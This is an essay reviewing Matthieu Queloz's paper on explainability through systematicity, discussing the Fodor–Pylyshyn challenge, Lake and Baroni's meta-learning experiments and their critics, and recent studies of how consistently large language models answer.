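# Matthieu Queloz's "Explainability Through Systematicity" and the hard systematicity challenge for AI

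## The paper and the older debate it answers

In *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that the demand for explainable artificial intelligence (AI) is part of an older and broader demand that thought should form a consistent, coherent and comprehensive whole resting on few principles. He calls the task of building neural networks that work towards such a whole the "hard systematicity challenge". The name distinguishes it from a narrower challenge that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn posed to neural networks in 1988.

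Queloz works at the Institute of Philosophy of the University of Bern. "Explainability Through Systematicity" is a 39-page open-access article in *Minds and Machines* (volume 35, article 35), a peer-reviewed Springer journal for the philosophy of AI and cognitive science. The journal received it in July 2024, and accepted and published it in July 2025. In an earlier draft, titled *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz made the same main argument but a stronger claim about how far researchers had already met the 1988 challenge.

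A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training changes these strengths until inputs lead to the desired outputs, and the resulting function is usually too complex for anyone to follow. Queloz distinguishes two kinds of opacity that result. Mechanistic opacity is our inability to follow how the network's inner workings turn input into output, while rational opacity is our inability to see how an output came about and why we should accept it. Either can occur without the other. An engineer could trace every multiplication by which a network turned a scan into the word "malignant" and still be unable to give the patient a reason to accept the diagnosis. A human radiologist's brain is as mechanistically opaque as any network, yet she can point to the shadow on the image and say what it usually means.

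Queloz addresses rational opacity mainly on behalf of people who use AI models. He grants that developers may mainly need mechanistic explanations, so his article does not contribute to research on how networks compute internally.

Queloz goes back to 1988 because he wants to call the wider demand a demand for "the systematicity of thought", a phrase cognitive scientists have used for something much narrower for more than three decades. He believes the narrow sense has obscured the wider one, and he spends about nine pages clearing it away.

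### The argument of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the classical view that thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of discrete symbols, much as in a conventional computer. They argued against connectionism, the view that neural networks can model thinking without any such manipulation.

They began by observing that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". (Their own example used "the girl"; later writers, including Queloz, prefer "Mary".) This pattern is called Fodorian systematicity. It concerns what people are able to think, not what they believe. Most people who believe that humans walk dogs do not believe that dogs walk humans, but they are able to think it.

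Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising an enormous phrase book. Someone who had memorised the phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas native speakers are never in that position. The obvious explanation is that sentences have parts. Anyone who knows the words, and knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, can understand both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn then applied the same argument to thought. If anyone who can think one of these thoughts can also think the other, the mental representations behind them must consist of the same parts. They concluded that there is a "language of thought", and that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level at which it represents the world.

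The argument is clever partly because it assumes so little. Its premise is only that nobody has a "punctate" mind, one that can think, say, seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others. Linguists had long argued for inner structure from the claim that people can in principle understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists could reject as an idealisation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what explains the pattern. They accepted that a network could show it, and said outright that engineers could implement a classical architecture in a network. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate the question with a language that has exactly four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A plain list of the four would produce flawless behaviour. But if every speaker turned out to have all four sentences, and none had only three, an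 analysis into two names and a relation would explain why, and the list would not. Connectionists can explain the pattern by building in parts and rules, but Fodor and Pylyshyn will then reply that they have merely implemented the classical theory on new hardware.

It is less clear than this suggests that the classical theory explains the pattern, a doubt Queloz leaves to a footnote. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) retell a counterexample from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, a symbol-processing machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". The machine has this gap even though its representations have parts. Goodale and Mascarenhas answer that such a machine needs an extra restriction in its grammar, so a symbolic system is systematic by default and has gaps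 only when somebody adds them. That seems right, and it gives the classical theory an advantage, though hardly a proof. It is also a weaker claim than the one Fodor later made with Brian McLaughlin, that the pattern should follow as a matter of law.

### Queloz's two replies

Queloz thinks high test scores would not be enough to answer Fodor, because Fodor argues from the pattern to a theory of mind through a series of inferences. Queloz disputes two of those inferences.

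Queloz first replies that "the systematicity of thought" is ambiguous, because "thought" can mean either the activity of thinking or what someone thinks. The phrase can refer to a pattern in people's thinking, such as the fact that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. It can also refer to the inner structure of a single thought, made of parts that can recombine, which Queloz calls microsystematicity. (He later distinguishes two further senses, which concern how whole bodies of thought fit together.) Fodor starts from the pattern in thinking and infers that what people think has recombinable parts, which hardly anyone disputes. He then infers that each person thinks in a private system of inner symbols, and Queloz rejects this step.

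Queloz draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who also held that thoughts have structure. Evans argued that anyone who can think that John is happy, and who has the concept of sadness, must be equipped to think that John is sad. But he explained this through abilities. Someone who thinks that John is happy and later that Harry is happy exercises the same conceptual ability twice, which doesn't require her to handle a mental symbol. Queloz adds that the explanation may run the opposite way from Fodor's, with thought getting its structure from how people acquire and exercise such abilities, largely by growing up in a culture and a language.

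Fodor and Pylyshyn were aware of the ambiguity. In a footnote that Queloz cites, they warned that a complex content does not imply a complex representation. They argued for inner symbols by inference to the best explanation, remarking that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". Queloz's reply is therefore only as strong as Evans's alternative, which explains little. It leaves unclear why the ability to think about loving should include the ability to think about it in both directions. If that is simply what having the concept means, the alternative only renames the pattern. If it comes from how people learn, the alternative needs an account of that learning, and Queloz gives only a sketch.

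In the earlier draft, Queloz reports that Gemini 1.5, a Google model of 2024, could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify her son. This is a failure to recall a fact, and it does not prove that the model could not process the reversed sentence. But it shows that something learned in one direction may not be available in the other. Any account of acquired abilities therefore has to explain why people who can think that John loves Mary can always think that Mary loves John. The first reply shows that one can accept this pattern without accepting a language of thought, but it does not give connectionists the explanation that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for.

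The second reply concerns meaning. In later work Fodor argued that the pattern also supports atomism, the view that each concept has a fixed meaning independent of every other concept. A network instead spreads meaning over many units whose activity depends on their neighbours. This commits connectionists to some form of holism, the view that a thought's meaning depends on its relations to other thoughts.

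Queloz borrows a distinction from Robert Brandom, a philosopher who explains meaning through inference. Brandom accepts that people can build ever more complex thoughts out of simpler ones, such as "Harry doubts that Mary loves John" from "Mary loves John", but denies that the meaning of the result can be worked out from its parts alone. To understand "this is a dog", one has to know some of what it implies and rules out, such as that the thing is not a bird. A gadget that lit up in front of dogs and only dogs would let its owner sort dogs from everything else, but she would not understand the label "dog" if she knew nothing about what being a dog involves. People can therefore build thoughts recursively even though the meaning of each thought depends on its connections to others. Queloz even thinks the holist has the stronger position. Fodor treated the absence of punctate minds as a fact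 of experience that could have been otherwise, whereas for a holist a creature with a single isolated thought would not be thinking at all.

This is a good reply to atomism, though Queloz notes that Brandom's position has its critics. His further claim, that recursion is what thinking needs to be systematic, is doubtful. According to Aizawa, as Eponon and colleagues report him, a recursive grammar guarantees some connections between thoughts: a system that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, and the negation of that. It does not guarantee that a system that can represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". Holism leaves the same gap, because it requires anyone who grasps one thought to grasp others, but not necessarily the reversed one. Eponon and colleagues apply Aizawa's point to AI architectures in general and not to Queloz's use of Brandom, but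 it applies there too.

### Has the old challenge lost its force?

In the draft, Queloz wrote that the challenge "no longer seems a real challenge". In the published article he softened this to say that it has "lost much of its challengingness", but at the end of his replies he still describes the "empirical and theoretical hurdles for connectionism" as "now cleared". For the empirical part, he relies mainly on one experiment.

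In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni invented a small language in which strings of nonsense words stand for rows of coloured circles. Some words name a colour, and others are operations, such as "repeat the previous item three times". Twenty-five people studied 14 worked examples and then translated 10 new strings. They produced exactly the right row 80.7% of the time.

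The network was a standard transformer, the architecture behind LLMs (large language models, networks trained to predict text and then trained further to answer and act usefully). It was trained on a long stream of episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network received some worked examples and a query in one long input and had to produce the answer. The query used a word that the examples had shown only on its own, so the network had to combine it with the operations for the first time. Memorising meanings was useless because they changed between episodes. A general skill of inferring meanings from examples and combining them could help, and the method is called "meta-learning for compositionality" because the network learns how to learn. Lake and Baroni then froze the network's weights and gave it the same test as the people. The best training run got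 every item right when they took the network's most probable answer. When they sampled answers according to its probabilities, it got 82.4% right, close to the human figure. They concluded that they had "successfully" addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Goodale and Mascarenhas went back to this network in June 2026. They do not cite Queloz; their target is Lake and Baroni. Keeping the worked examples of the original test, they generated 100 new query strings and tried each under every pairing of words with colours. The network was right under all pairings for 51 strings, under some for 24, and under none for 25. (A zero is a little hard to read, since a network that always took a string in a second defensible way would also score zero.)

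They then looked closely at a string only slightly different from one the network had mastered. The network answered correctly in 1,993 of 4,320 trials (46%), or 70% if a second possible reading of the string also counts as correct. Brenden Lake himself suggested shuffling the order of the worked examples, in case the fixed order was causing the errors, and this raised the two figures to 64% and 86%. But neither the order of the examples nor the choice of colour should have affected the results. With the fixed order, the network was right 62% of the time when green was the colour it had seen only in isolation, and 16% of the time when that colour was yellow.

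The network failed more clearly outside its training range. During training, every operation had produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for "repeat *n* times" if *n* was in that range, though its accuracy fell as *n* rose. It could not learn "repeat nine times" or "repeat once", which leaves the item unchanged. With rules outside the range, it failed even when it could have copied the answer from the worked examples. And when Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on shorter and longer rules but none of length four, it did not reliably handle length four.

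A separate re-examination, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used combinations of operations that had already occurred among the 100,000 training episodes, ignoring which word carried which label, so good validation scores could owe much to memory. On its three worst episodes, the network answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of queries correctly, and in the worst one it repeatedly mixed up the words for "twice" and "thrice".

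This should worry Queloz less than the title of Goodale and Mascarenhas's paper implies, as far as behaviour goes. They did not test people on their new strings, and people were right only about 80% of the time on the old ones, though it would be surprising if anyone who had learned "three times" and "five times" got "four times" wrong. More importantly, they tested one small network trained only on a task about coloured circles, which is too narrow a basis for their conclusion about current neural networks with generic architectures. The only LLM involved is GPT-4, and its 58% score on Lake and Baroni's task in 2023 is very little evidence about the LLMs of 2026.

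Their other objection would apply even if the network had scored perfectly. Lake and Baroni measured what the network does but did not explain why training of this kind must lead to systematic behaviour, or what accounts for such behaviour when it appears, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked. Woydt and colleagues set a slightly different standard. They say that a single successful network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that one could exist, but that a training method that reliably produced such networks would.

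Examining a network's inner states can help move from test scores towards an explanation. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) distinguish systematic behaviour, meaning right answers on new combinations, from systematic representations, meaning inner states built from reusable parts. A network can behave systematically without such representations if the test allows shortcuts, and it can also have them and fail to use them. In one experiment they describe, researchers could read the relevant variables off a transformer's inner states, but the transformer still failed on unfamiliar tasks because it did not use them. In another, a network trained on Manhattan taxi journeys predicted turns very well, but the map implicit in its predictions contained streets that do not exist, and its route-finding broke down when the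 researchers forced detours. However, some large language models do seem to have a mechanism that ties each entity to its properties. Vegner and colleagues call the evidence mixed, and they ask anyone who claims to have met the 1988 challenge to show what the representations are like. They add that systematic behaviour without systematic representations would defeat Fodor and Pylyshyn outright. Lake and Baroni tested only behaviour, so they showed neither that their network had systematic representations nor that it succeeded without them. "Lost much of its challengingness" is therefore a fair description of the progress in performance since 1988, but nothing in this literature justifies calling the challenge "now cleared".

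Most of Queloz's case still holds. Anyone can ask whether a body of claims contradicts itself or leaves gaps, whatever kind of machine produced it. A classical symbol processor with perfect Fodorian systematicity could store both "John loves Mary" and "John loves nobody" without detecting the contradiction. Queloz uses "macrosystematicity" for the degree to which many thoughts fit into one ordered whole. If there are good reasons to want this from AI, they hold whether or not connectionists ever meet Fodor's challenge.

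His account of what remains to be done has a more serious problem. Queloz writes as if researchers could finish with the old challenge and move on to the hard one. Yet he defines the hard challenge as sensitivity to the structure of thought "not merely in the narrow sense" but in the wider one too, so a network that fails the old test has not passed the new one. The two are also linked in practice, because to notice that two claims conflict, a system has to draw the same inference whatever the claims are about. If it can infer "*p*" from "*p* and *q*" for some subjects but not others, much as Lake and Baroni's network handled green but not yellow, it will catch one contradiction and miss another of the same form. This objection follows from comparing the two definitions; neither Goodale and Mascarenhas nor Woydt and colleagues raise it against him.

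Fodor and Pylyshyn cared most about explaining why every mind of a certain kind must be able to recombine ideas. Queloz can leave that question open without much harm to his project, because people who rely on a model's answers need it to recombine ideas dependably but don't need a theory of why all such minds must be able to. If the LLMs people actually use recombine ideas unreliably, that would damage his project directly, and we can't learn how unreliable they are from a network trained on coloured circles.

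## What systematic thought is and why AI might need it

Queloz treats microsystematicity as all or nothing, since a thought either has recombinable parts or it doesn't. Macrosystematicity is a property that a body of claims can have to a greater or lesser degree. Other philosophers have listed nine or eleven aspects of it. Queloz lists five, because he thinks most of the others matter only in particular fields or fall under one of his.

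### Five dimensions

Suppose a hospital uses a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Its doctors give half the usual dose to patients whose kidneys work at less than half of normal capacity, and none to patients on dialysis, because the drug would build up in their blood. In four separate questions, a nurse asks an LLM what dose to give a patient with healthy kidneys, a patient at 40% of normal capacity, an eighty-year-old at 40%, and a patient on dialysis. She then asks why the doses differ. The LLM's answers could fall short on each of Queloz's dimensions of systematicity.

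| Dimension | What it requires | A flaw in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | No contradictions | The patient at 40% gets half a dose, but the closing explanation implies a full dose for anyone above 30% |
| Coherence | Claims that support one another | The doses are right, but the only reason offered is that the drug is decades old, which supports none of them |
| Comprehensiveness | No gaps | There is no answer for the patient on dialysis |
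| Principledness | General principles that cover the particular claims | Every dose is right, but no rule connects them |
| Parsimony | No more principles than necessary | There are separate rules for the middle-aged, the elderly and dialysis patients, where one rule about kidney capacity would do |

The five dimensions are not independent. Parsimony is a merit only when some principles support the answers. A bare list of doses is as parsimonious as possible, but only because it contains no principles. Queloz calls the five dimensions a metric, but he gives no units and no way to add them up. Removing a contradiction usually improves a set of answers, but it is unclear whether a set with one contradiction and no gaps is better than a set with three gaps and no contradictions.

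Queloz admits that the dimensions can conflict. If the doctors want to cover pregnant patients and patients on a second drug, they may have to add rules, gaining comprehensiveness but losing parsimony. A new general principle may also contradict judgements that nobody wants to give up. He compares balancing the dimensions to designing a car, where engineers weigh speed against safety.

The ideal has a long history, and Queloz draws mainly on three eighteenth-century philosophers. In a Latin treatise of 1729, Christian Wolff defined a systematic intellect as one that connects general propositions by proving some from others (modern edition, *Über den Unterschied zwischen einem systematischen und einem nicht-systematischen Verstand*, 2019). His model was Euclid. Johann Heinrich Lambert stressed completeness. His example was trigonometry, in which every problem about the sides and angles of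 a triangle belongs to one of a few types with known solutions. Immanuel Kant defined a system as many pieces of knowledge unified "under one idea" (trans. Guyer and Wood, 2013). For him, the idea of the whole comes first and determines the place of every part.

These may not be the same ideal. Blomme (2015), in *La notion de ‘système’ chez Wolff, Lambert et Kant*, argues that Kant's conception differs from those of his predecessors and has little in common with what people now mean by systematicity. This correction seems fair, since none of the five dimensions requires an idea of the whole that precedes its parts, and few LLM users want proofs like Wolff's. The list is better read as Queloz's own distillation of the tradition. This does little to weaken his argument, which rests on what systematic thought does for people and not on who first described it.

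The chemist Robert Boyle was one of the tradition's doubters. According to Michael Albrecht's introduction to the Wolff edition, Boyle declined to write complete systems of natural philosophy and recommended loose essays instead, because a complete system would require more experiments than an investigator could manage. His worry applies to LLMs as well. Truth is not among the five dimensions of systematicity, and an honest "I don't know" makes a model's answers less comprehensive. Developers who reward comprehensiveness in a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will therefore reward it for making things up.

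### An ideal that nobody reaches

Macrosystematicity is a property of a body of claims. Queloz's fourth and last sense of "the systematicity of thought" is the standard that thinkers should work towards a body of claims with this property. He follows Kant in calling this standard a regulative ideal, meaning that it guides a practice although nobody ever fully reaches it.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant explains how something unreal can guide us. He writes that systematic unity is "only a projected unity", to be treated as a problem and not as a given. For example, the human mind seems to have many separate powers, such as sensation, imagination, memory and wit. Reason directs us to look for a hidden identity among them, perhaps by asking whether memory might simply be imagination combined with consciousness. The search is worthwhile even if we don't believe that one basic power underlies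 them all, because it can reveal connections we would otherwise miss. Queloz compares the ideal of systematic unity to the vanishing point in a perspective drawing, which organises the picture without being a thing in the scene.

Kant attributed to reason a "twofold, self-conflicting interest" in both general kinds and the variety of particular things, so he did not think that more unity is always better. He observed that some students of nature are almost hostile to variety, while others keep drawing distinctions until there is hardly any hope of finding general principles. The conflict between parsimony and comprehensiveness is therefore at least as old as the *Critique*.

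Queloz argues that people need an ideal of consistency because they constantly contradict themselves. Creatures who could not contradict themselves would have no use for a norm against it. This is his reply to those who ask why we should expect machines to be more consistent than people. It is a good defence of the ideal for people, but it does not show that the ideal should apply to machines too, and Queloz doesn't claim that it does. To show that, he needs to know what people gain from systematic thought and whether they would gain the same from systematic AI.

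The ideal also requires claims to be explicit before the other five demands can apply, since nobody can check claims for consistency until someone has stated them. Queloz counted explicitness as a sixth dimension in his earlier draft but made it a precondition of the other five in the article, which is an improvement. If a nurse always gives the right dose by feel, her colleagues have no stated reasoning to examine. Once she says "I go by age", one of them can ask about the young patient with failing kidneys. Queloz's own example is ethics, where people have to turn the values implicit in their conduct into claims before they can decide which are principles, which are applications, and which they should drop.

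This implies, though Queloz does not say so, that there is very little to assess for macrosystematicity in a network that labels scans "malignant" or "benign" until someone supplies an explanation along with the label. Such a network produces hardly any statements, whereas an LLM produces many.

### What systematic thought does for people

Queloz identifies five functions of systematization. People can put their thoughts in order without having any of these in mind. The constitutive function is that some striving for consistency is part of what makes anything count as cognition. The hermeneutic function is to let us understand claims through their connections to each other. The epistemological function is to help us decide whether to accept a claim by fitting it into what we already accept. The critical function is to expose conflicts among our beliefs when we try to make them fit together.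 The didactic function is to make material easier to teach, believe and remember. The epistemological and critical functions also bear on when to trust a model.

The argument for the constitutive function starts from a stick that looks straight in the air and bent when half-submerged in water. Most people conclude that one of these appearances is misleading. But someone might see the stick as rigid and straight, then as rigid and bent, and be completely indifferent to the conflict. She couldn't be treating these as two appearances of one stick, because no rigid stick is both straight and bent. If she were equally indifferent to every other conflict, her perceptions would no longer be about objects. A muddled thinker may never resolve her contradictions, but being bothered by them is enough for her to be thinking about a world.

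This seems to contradict Kant, who wrote that ideas such as systematic unity "never allow of any constitutive employment", but the two partly mean different things by "constitutive". Kant meant that we cannot learn from the ideal what objects there are. Queloz means that a creature without the ideal would not be thinking, and Kant comes close to agreeing when he writes that without the law that makes us seek unity we would have "no coherent employment of the understanding". But Kant had in mind the unity of nature under ever more general laws, and the stick example does not show that thought requires seeking that. It shows that a thinker has to mind contradictions, not that she has to try to get by with few principles or leave no gaps. Queloz says that the constitutive function may require only a minimum of consistency and coherence. The most fundamental function he gives the ideal therefore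 supports only its least demanding part.

Queloz carries the argument over to AI without assuming that any model is conscious. If a system believes both a claim and its opposite, it is unclear to an outside observer in what sense it still believes the claim. The philosopher Bernard Williams observed that when a person's beliefs change too often for reasons unrelated to the world, we eventually stop regarding them as beliefs and see something more like moods. Queloz thinks that if an LLM did the same, we would stop seeing it as intelligent. He concludes that we can read a model's sentences as expressing beliefs only if we can interpret the model as striving for consistency, by which he means a robust disposition, not a desire.

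This function applies best to robots. If a robot's camera shows an empty table while its language component reports a cup, the robot has to treat the mismatch as an error to correct. Otherwise the image and the report do not represent the same table, and the robot will try to grip a cup that isn't there. In the draft, Queloz based the whole function on such machines and thought that a language model on its own did not need to be nearly as systematic.

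The argument is weaker when extended to LLMs. When a library's books contradict one another, we conclude that the library has no opinions, but the books are still about something. Likewise, an LLM's sentences can inform a reader whether or not the model has a point of view. The argument gives a plausible condition for calling an LLM a believer, but no reason to build one that meets it. Queloz more or less grants this when he says that the need "comes from us". The argument also does not settle whether current models fail the condition. Eponon and colleagues argue that nothing in the structure of current architectures favours systematicity, but the condition concerns how a trained model behaves, and training might make a model sensitive to contradiction even if its architecture does not guarantee it.

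The hermeneutic function builds on the holism that Queloz defended against Fodor, on which understanding a claim means knowing what it implies and excludes. He follows Brandom in treating understanding as the ability to find one's way around these connections, rather than as an inner light bulb that suddenly comes on. In applying this to AI, he is concerned with the user's understanding. If a network produces a bare hypothesis, scientists may not properly understand it until they see how it agrees with the data, which observations support it, and which general principles it applies. A model that accurately set out those connections would help them, whether or not it understood anything itself.

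This step is sounder, because it does not depend on whether the model has a mind. Its weak point is the word "understand", which covers both knowing what a claim means and knowing why it is true. Queloz deliberately sets such differences aside because he thinks inferential connections matter to both, but the difference is important for his conclusion about AI. The nurse who reads "give half the dose" knows what it means, because she already knows that it implies one tablet and excludes two. She needs nothing more from the model for that. If she wants to know why, she needs to hear about the kidneys, though a pharmacologist might not need even that. Holism about meaning shows that someone must grasp some connections, but not that the model must supply them or that they must form a comprehensive whole. How much the model should spell out depends on what the reader already knows and what she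 wants to know.

The didactic function is the easiest to carry over to AI. Psychologists have found that people take in complex material more easily when it is well organised, and remember more of it when they can break it into a few meaningful chunks (about seven, in George Miller's 1956 study). The word "system" owes part of its history to teaching. In ancient Greek it referred to flocks of animals and formations of soldiers, but in the sixteenth century Protestant theologians began to publish overviews of the new doctrines under that name, to help followers who were confused about what they were supposed to believe. Queloz sees LLMs as successors to such books, with the advantage that readers can keep asking questions. Unlike a search engine, which returns a list of links, an LLM can connect what the linked pages contain and explain any part further.

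This is plausible, but it supports less than Queloz needs, because much of what makes a text easy to learn is not systematic in his sense. Wolff complained about books that were called systems but only collected everything on a subject in one place, without showing how knowledge of one thing depends on knowledge of another. Such a book may still help readers remember its contents, as a rhyme or an alphabetical list can.

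The more serious difficulty is that order makes a text persuasive whether or not it is true. Queloz lists persuasion among the benefits and cites research in which people found coherently organised messages more credible. He attributes this to our habit of treating systematicity as a mark of truth. But Lutherans and Calvinists both wrote systems of theology, and they contradicted each other about what happens at communion, so at least one side's system contained errors. An LLM could also be systematic and wrong about the kidney drug. If it started from the wrong threshold, say a quarter of normal capacity where the guideline has a half, it could still derive a dose for every patient from one clear rule, with no contradictions or gaps. Patients at 40% would get twice the dose they should, and the nurse would find the mistake easier to believe and harder to forget than if the answers had been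 disorganised.

### How systematic a given model needs to be

Queloz thinks that how systematic an AI model should be depends on which functions of systematization it needs to serve, and for whom. An AI that derived all its remarks from first principles would be useless for most conversation, and he notes that people, too, can systematize "to the point of being a bore". Requiring every model to serve all five functions for every conceivable person would be extraordinarily demanding, since the more varied the audience, the fewer concepts and assumptions its members share for an explanation to start from. Real cases lie between that extreme and the opposite one, where no model needs to be systematic at all.

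A physicist doing fundamental research who asks an AI model to explain an unexpected measurement has to understand the resulting hypothesis and decide whether to accept it. The hypothesis must at least be consistent with the existing data. It must also be coherent, so that she can see which observations support it. Fundamental research tries to trace many phenomena to a few general laws, so a hypothesis that needed a new principle for every new measurement would be of no use to her. The model's hypothesis should therefore also be principled, parsimonious and comprehensive.

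For a companion chatbot, by contrast, Queloz stresses the constitutive function, because the user wants to feel that she is talking to someone with a perspective of their own. If the chatbot says on Monday that it loves the sea and on Friday that it has always hated it, she loses that feeling. Consistency matters most, and limited coherence and principledness are enough. Comprehensiveness and parsimony hardly matter, since people don't want a friend's tastes to be derived from a few principles.

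So the rule gives some guidance. The developers of the research assistant should concentrate on how well it supports its hypotheses, and the developers of the companion on whether it contradicts itself. But the two cases also differ in how much text has to be systematic, which none of the three parameters covers. The physicist may need a single page that is systematic in depth, while the companion needs only shallow consistency, but over months of conversation. Developers have to work out for themselves which stretch of text to check.

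They also have to decide how much weight each dimension deserves, and Queloz has changed his mind about this. In the draft, he held that parsimony does not necessarily play a large role in understanding, outside special fields such as fundamental physics. In the article, he holds that parsimony does matter because it gives understanding its unifying power. Either view is defensible, but the function is the same in both versions, so naming the function cannot determine the weight.

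It is harder to tell what people need from what they would like. In support of the companion case, Queloz cites a study in which people who perceived companion chatbots as more conscious and humanlike also reported greater benefits to their social health. This is a correlation, and people who benefit from a chatbot may come to see it as more humanlike as a result. Even if the impression of a mind does produce the benefit, it may be false, and a more consistent chatbot would strengthen it. Queloz makes the right degree of systematicity proportional to need, but he offers no test for whether a user needs such an impression or merely enjoys it.

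Finally, knowing which model is in use does little to settle how systematic its answers should be when the same LLM serves the physicist, the nurse and the lonely user. Even one user's needs can change within a conversation. Someone chatting to her AI companion about the sea may then ask how many of her kidney tablets she can safely take, and she needs a well-supported answer with no gaps. Queloz counts it as a strength of these models that they can adapt how systematic their answers are from one moment to the next. It is a strength, but it requires the model to make the judgement that the rule leaves open, and to notice from a line or two of text that the subject has changed.

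## Whether language models meet the hard challenge

A model must be able to give systematic answers before it can adjust how systematic they are. The hard systematicity challenge is to build neural networks that strive for all five dimensions of systematicity. In 2025 Queloz judged that LLMs had yet to meet it.

Queloz defines striving as having two robust dispositions. The first is to produce outputs that fit the five dimensions. The second is to detect departures from them and correct or at least mitigate those departures, either unprompted or after outside feedback. A system can have both dispositions without desires or consciousness. He compares this to how an LLM handles grammar. It usually writes grammatical sentences and corrects the ones that aren't, so it makes sense to say that it strives for grammaticality.

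On this definition, a model that sometimes contradicts itself may still be striving, because it may repair the contradictions once they are pointed out. A model might also pass every consistency test without striving, if it made no attempt to resolve the conflict when shown two of its own answers that disagree. Most tests measure only whether answers agree, so they provide little evidence about whether models detect and correct their mistakes.

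### What training rewards

In the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. This objective doesn't explicitly reward consistency, and much of the text comes from people who contradict each other. But Queloz warns against inferring too much from the objective, because it does not determine how a model achieves it. If a medical report lists a penicillin allergy on its first page, a model that keeps track of the allergy will predict the later pages better than one that doesn't.

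Developers then fine-tune the model on example answers, and Queloz presumes that they avoid flagrantly inconsistent or incomplete ones. Next, human raters judge the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the model learns to produce answers that this network rates highly. Raters probably mark down answers that contradict themselves. These guesses about what developers and raters prefer are reasonable, but Queloz offers no measurement of either effect.

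Both stages work on one response at a time. A rater who reads one answer can't know whether the model told somebody else the opposite. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make the point formally in *Position*. Standard fine-tuning maximises a sum of terms log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to input *x*. Each term contains only one input and one answer, so no term compares two answers. To reward consistency directly, developers would need a function φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) that compares the answers to two related inputs, for example one that equals 0 if the answers agree and −1 if they conflict. They could then add the average of φ, multiplied by a weight, to the usual objective. They would still need the usual objective, because a model could avoid contradicting itself by answering every question with the same empty phrase.

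For facts, the gap is smaller than the formula implies. True statements never contradict each other, so a model that learned to answer every question correctly would be consistent without any training for consistency. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency may emerge at scale, but only if the training data are broad enough. When a model hasn't learned the correct answer, or none exists, training on single answers does not stop it from giving different people different answers.

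Queloz lists several remedies. Developers can train models directly for consistency, as *RoParQ* (2025) does with differently worded versions of the same question. They can let a model retrieve information from reliable databases, so that its answers reflect how the facts fit together. They can also have it check its own drafts or plan an outline before it writes. His account of training leaves out reasoning models, which Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe as models fine-tuned to write out a chain of thought before they respond. With a chain of thought, a model can detect a conflict before the user sees it, but only a conflict within the text in its context window.

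Checking can work well when something other than the model does it. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 test cases, each with several connected questions, and found that LLMs often gave answers that could not all be true. Their system extracts the claims behind the answers, uses a logic solver to find conflicts, and repairs them. This raised the score for consistency across a whole case from 0.56 to 0.94, without lowering accuracy on single questions.

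### What recent tests have found

Much of the evidence behind Queloz's 2025 verdict was already old. Most of the studies he cites date from 2021 to 2024. He also cites the philosopher Cameron Buckner, who was describing models at the level of GPT-3 when he complained of their "tendency to meander incoherently in longer conversations". Queloz adds that the models of 2025 were much more systematic.

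In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the most recent from spring 2025, on questions about facts and mathematics, using both the original wording and paraphrases. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and they removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so that only the wording of the question could explain a difference. Average accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points, but results changed on many individual questions. In the worst case, a model gave conflicting results on 47% of the questions. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems as originally worded, and 89.7% on average across all wordings.

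These figures only approximate how often models contradict themselves, because Faghih and colleagues sorted answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. A model therefore counts as conflicting if it answers one wording of a question and declines another, even though it has not contradicted itself. It also counts as consistent if it gives two different wrong dates, since both answers are incorrect.

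More recent models appear more consistent, though on easier tests. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) reports that both models' answers kept the same central meaning over 30 repetitions of each question about H5N1 bird flu, and across five rewordings. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) ran 270 questions about online security ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. The threshold was lenient, since answers counted as consistent if they were more likely to support each other than not. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude said in one run that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and the identity of the domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least nine for quality, so a reader who saw only one would have had little reason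 to doubt it.

Some of this inconsistency is probably guesswork. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) found across 26 models that answers are more likely to be correct if they shift less when irrelevant context changes. A model that hasn't learned a date and guesses differently each time is more like a person with no belief about it than one with contradictory beliefs, though this is hardly better for a user who needs the date.

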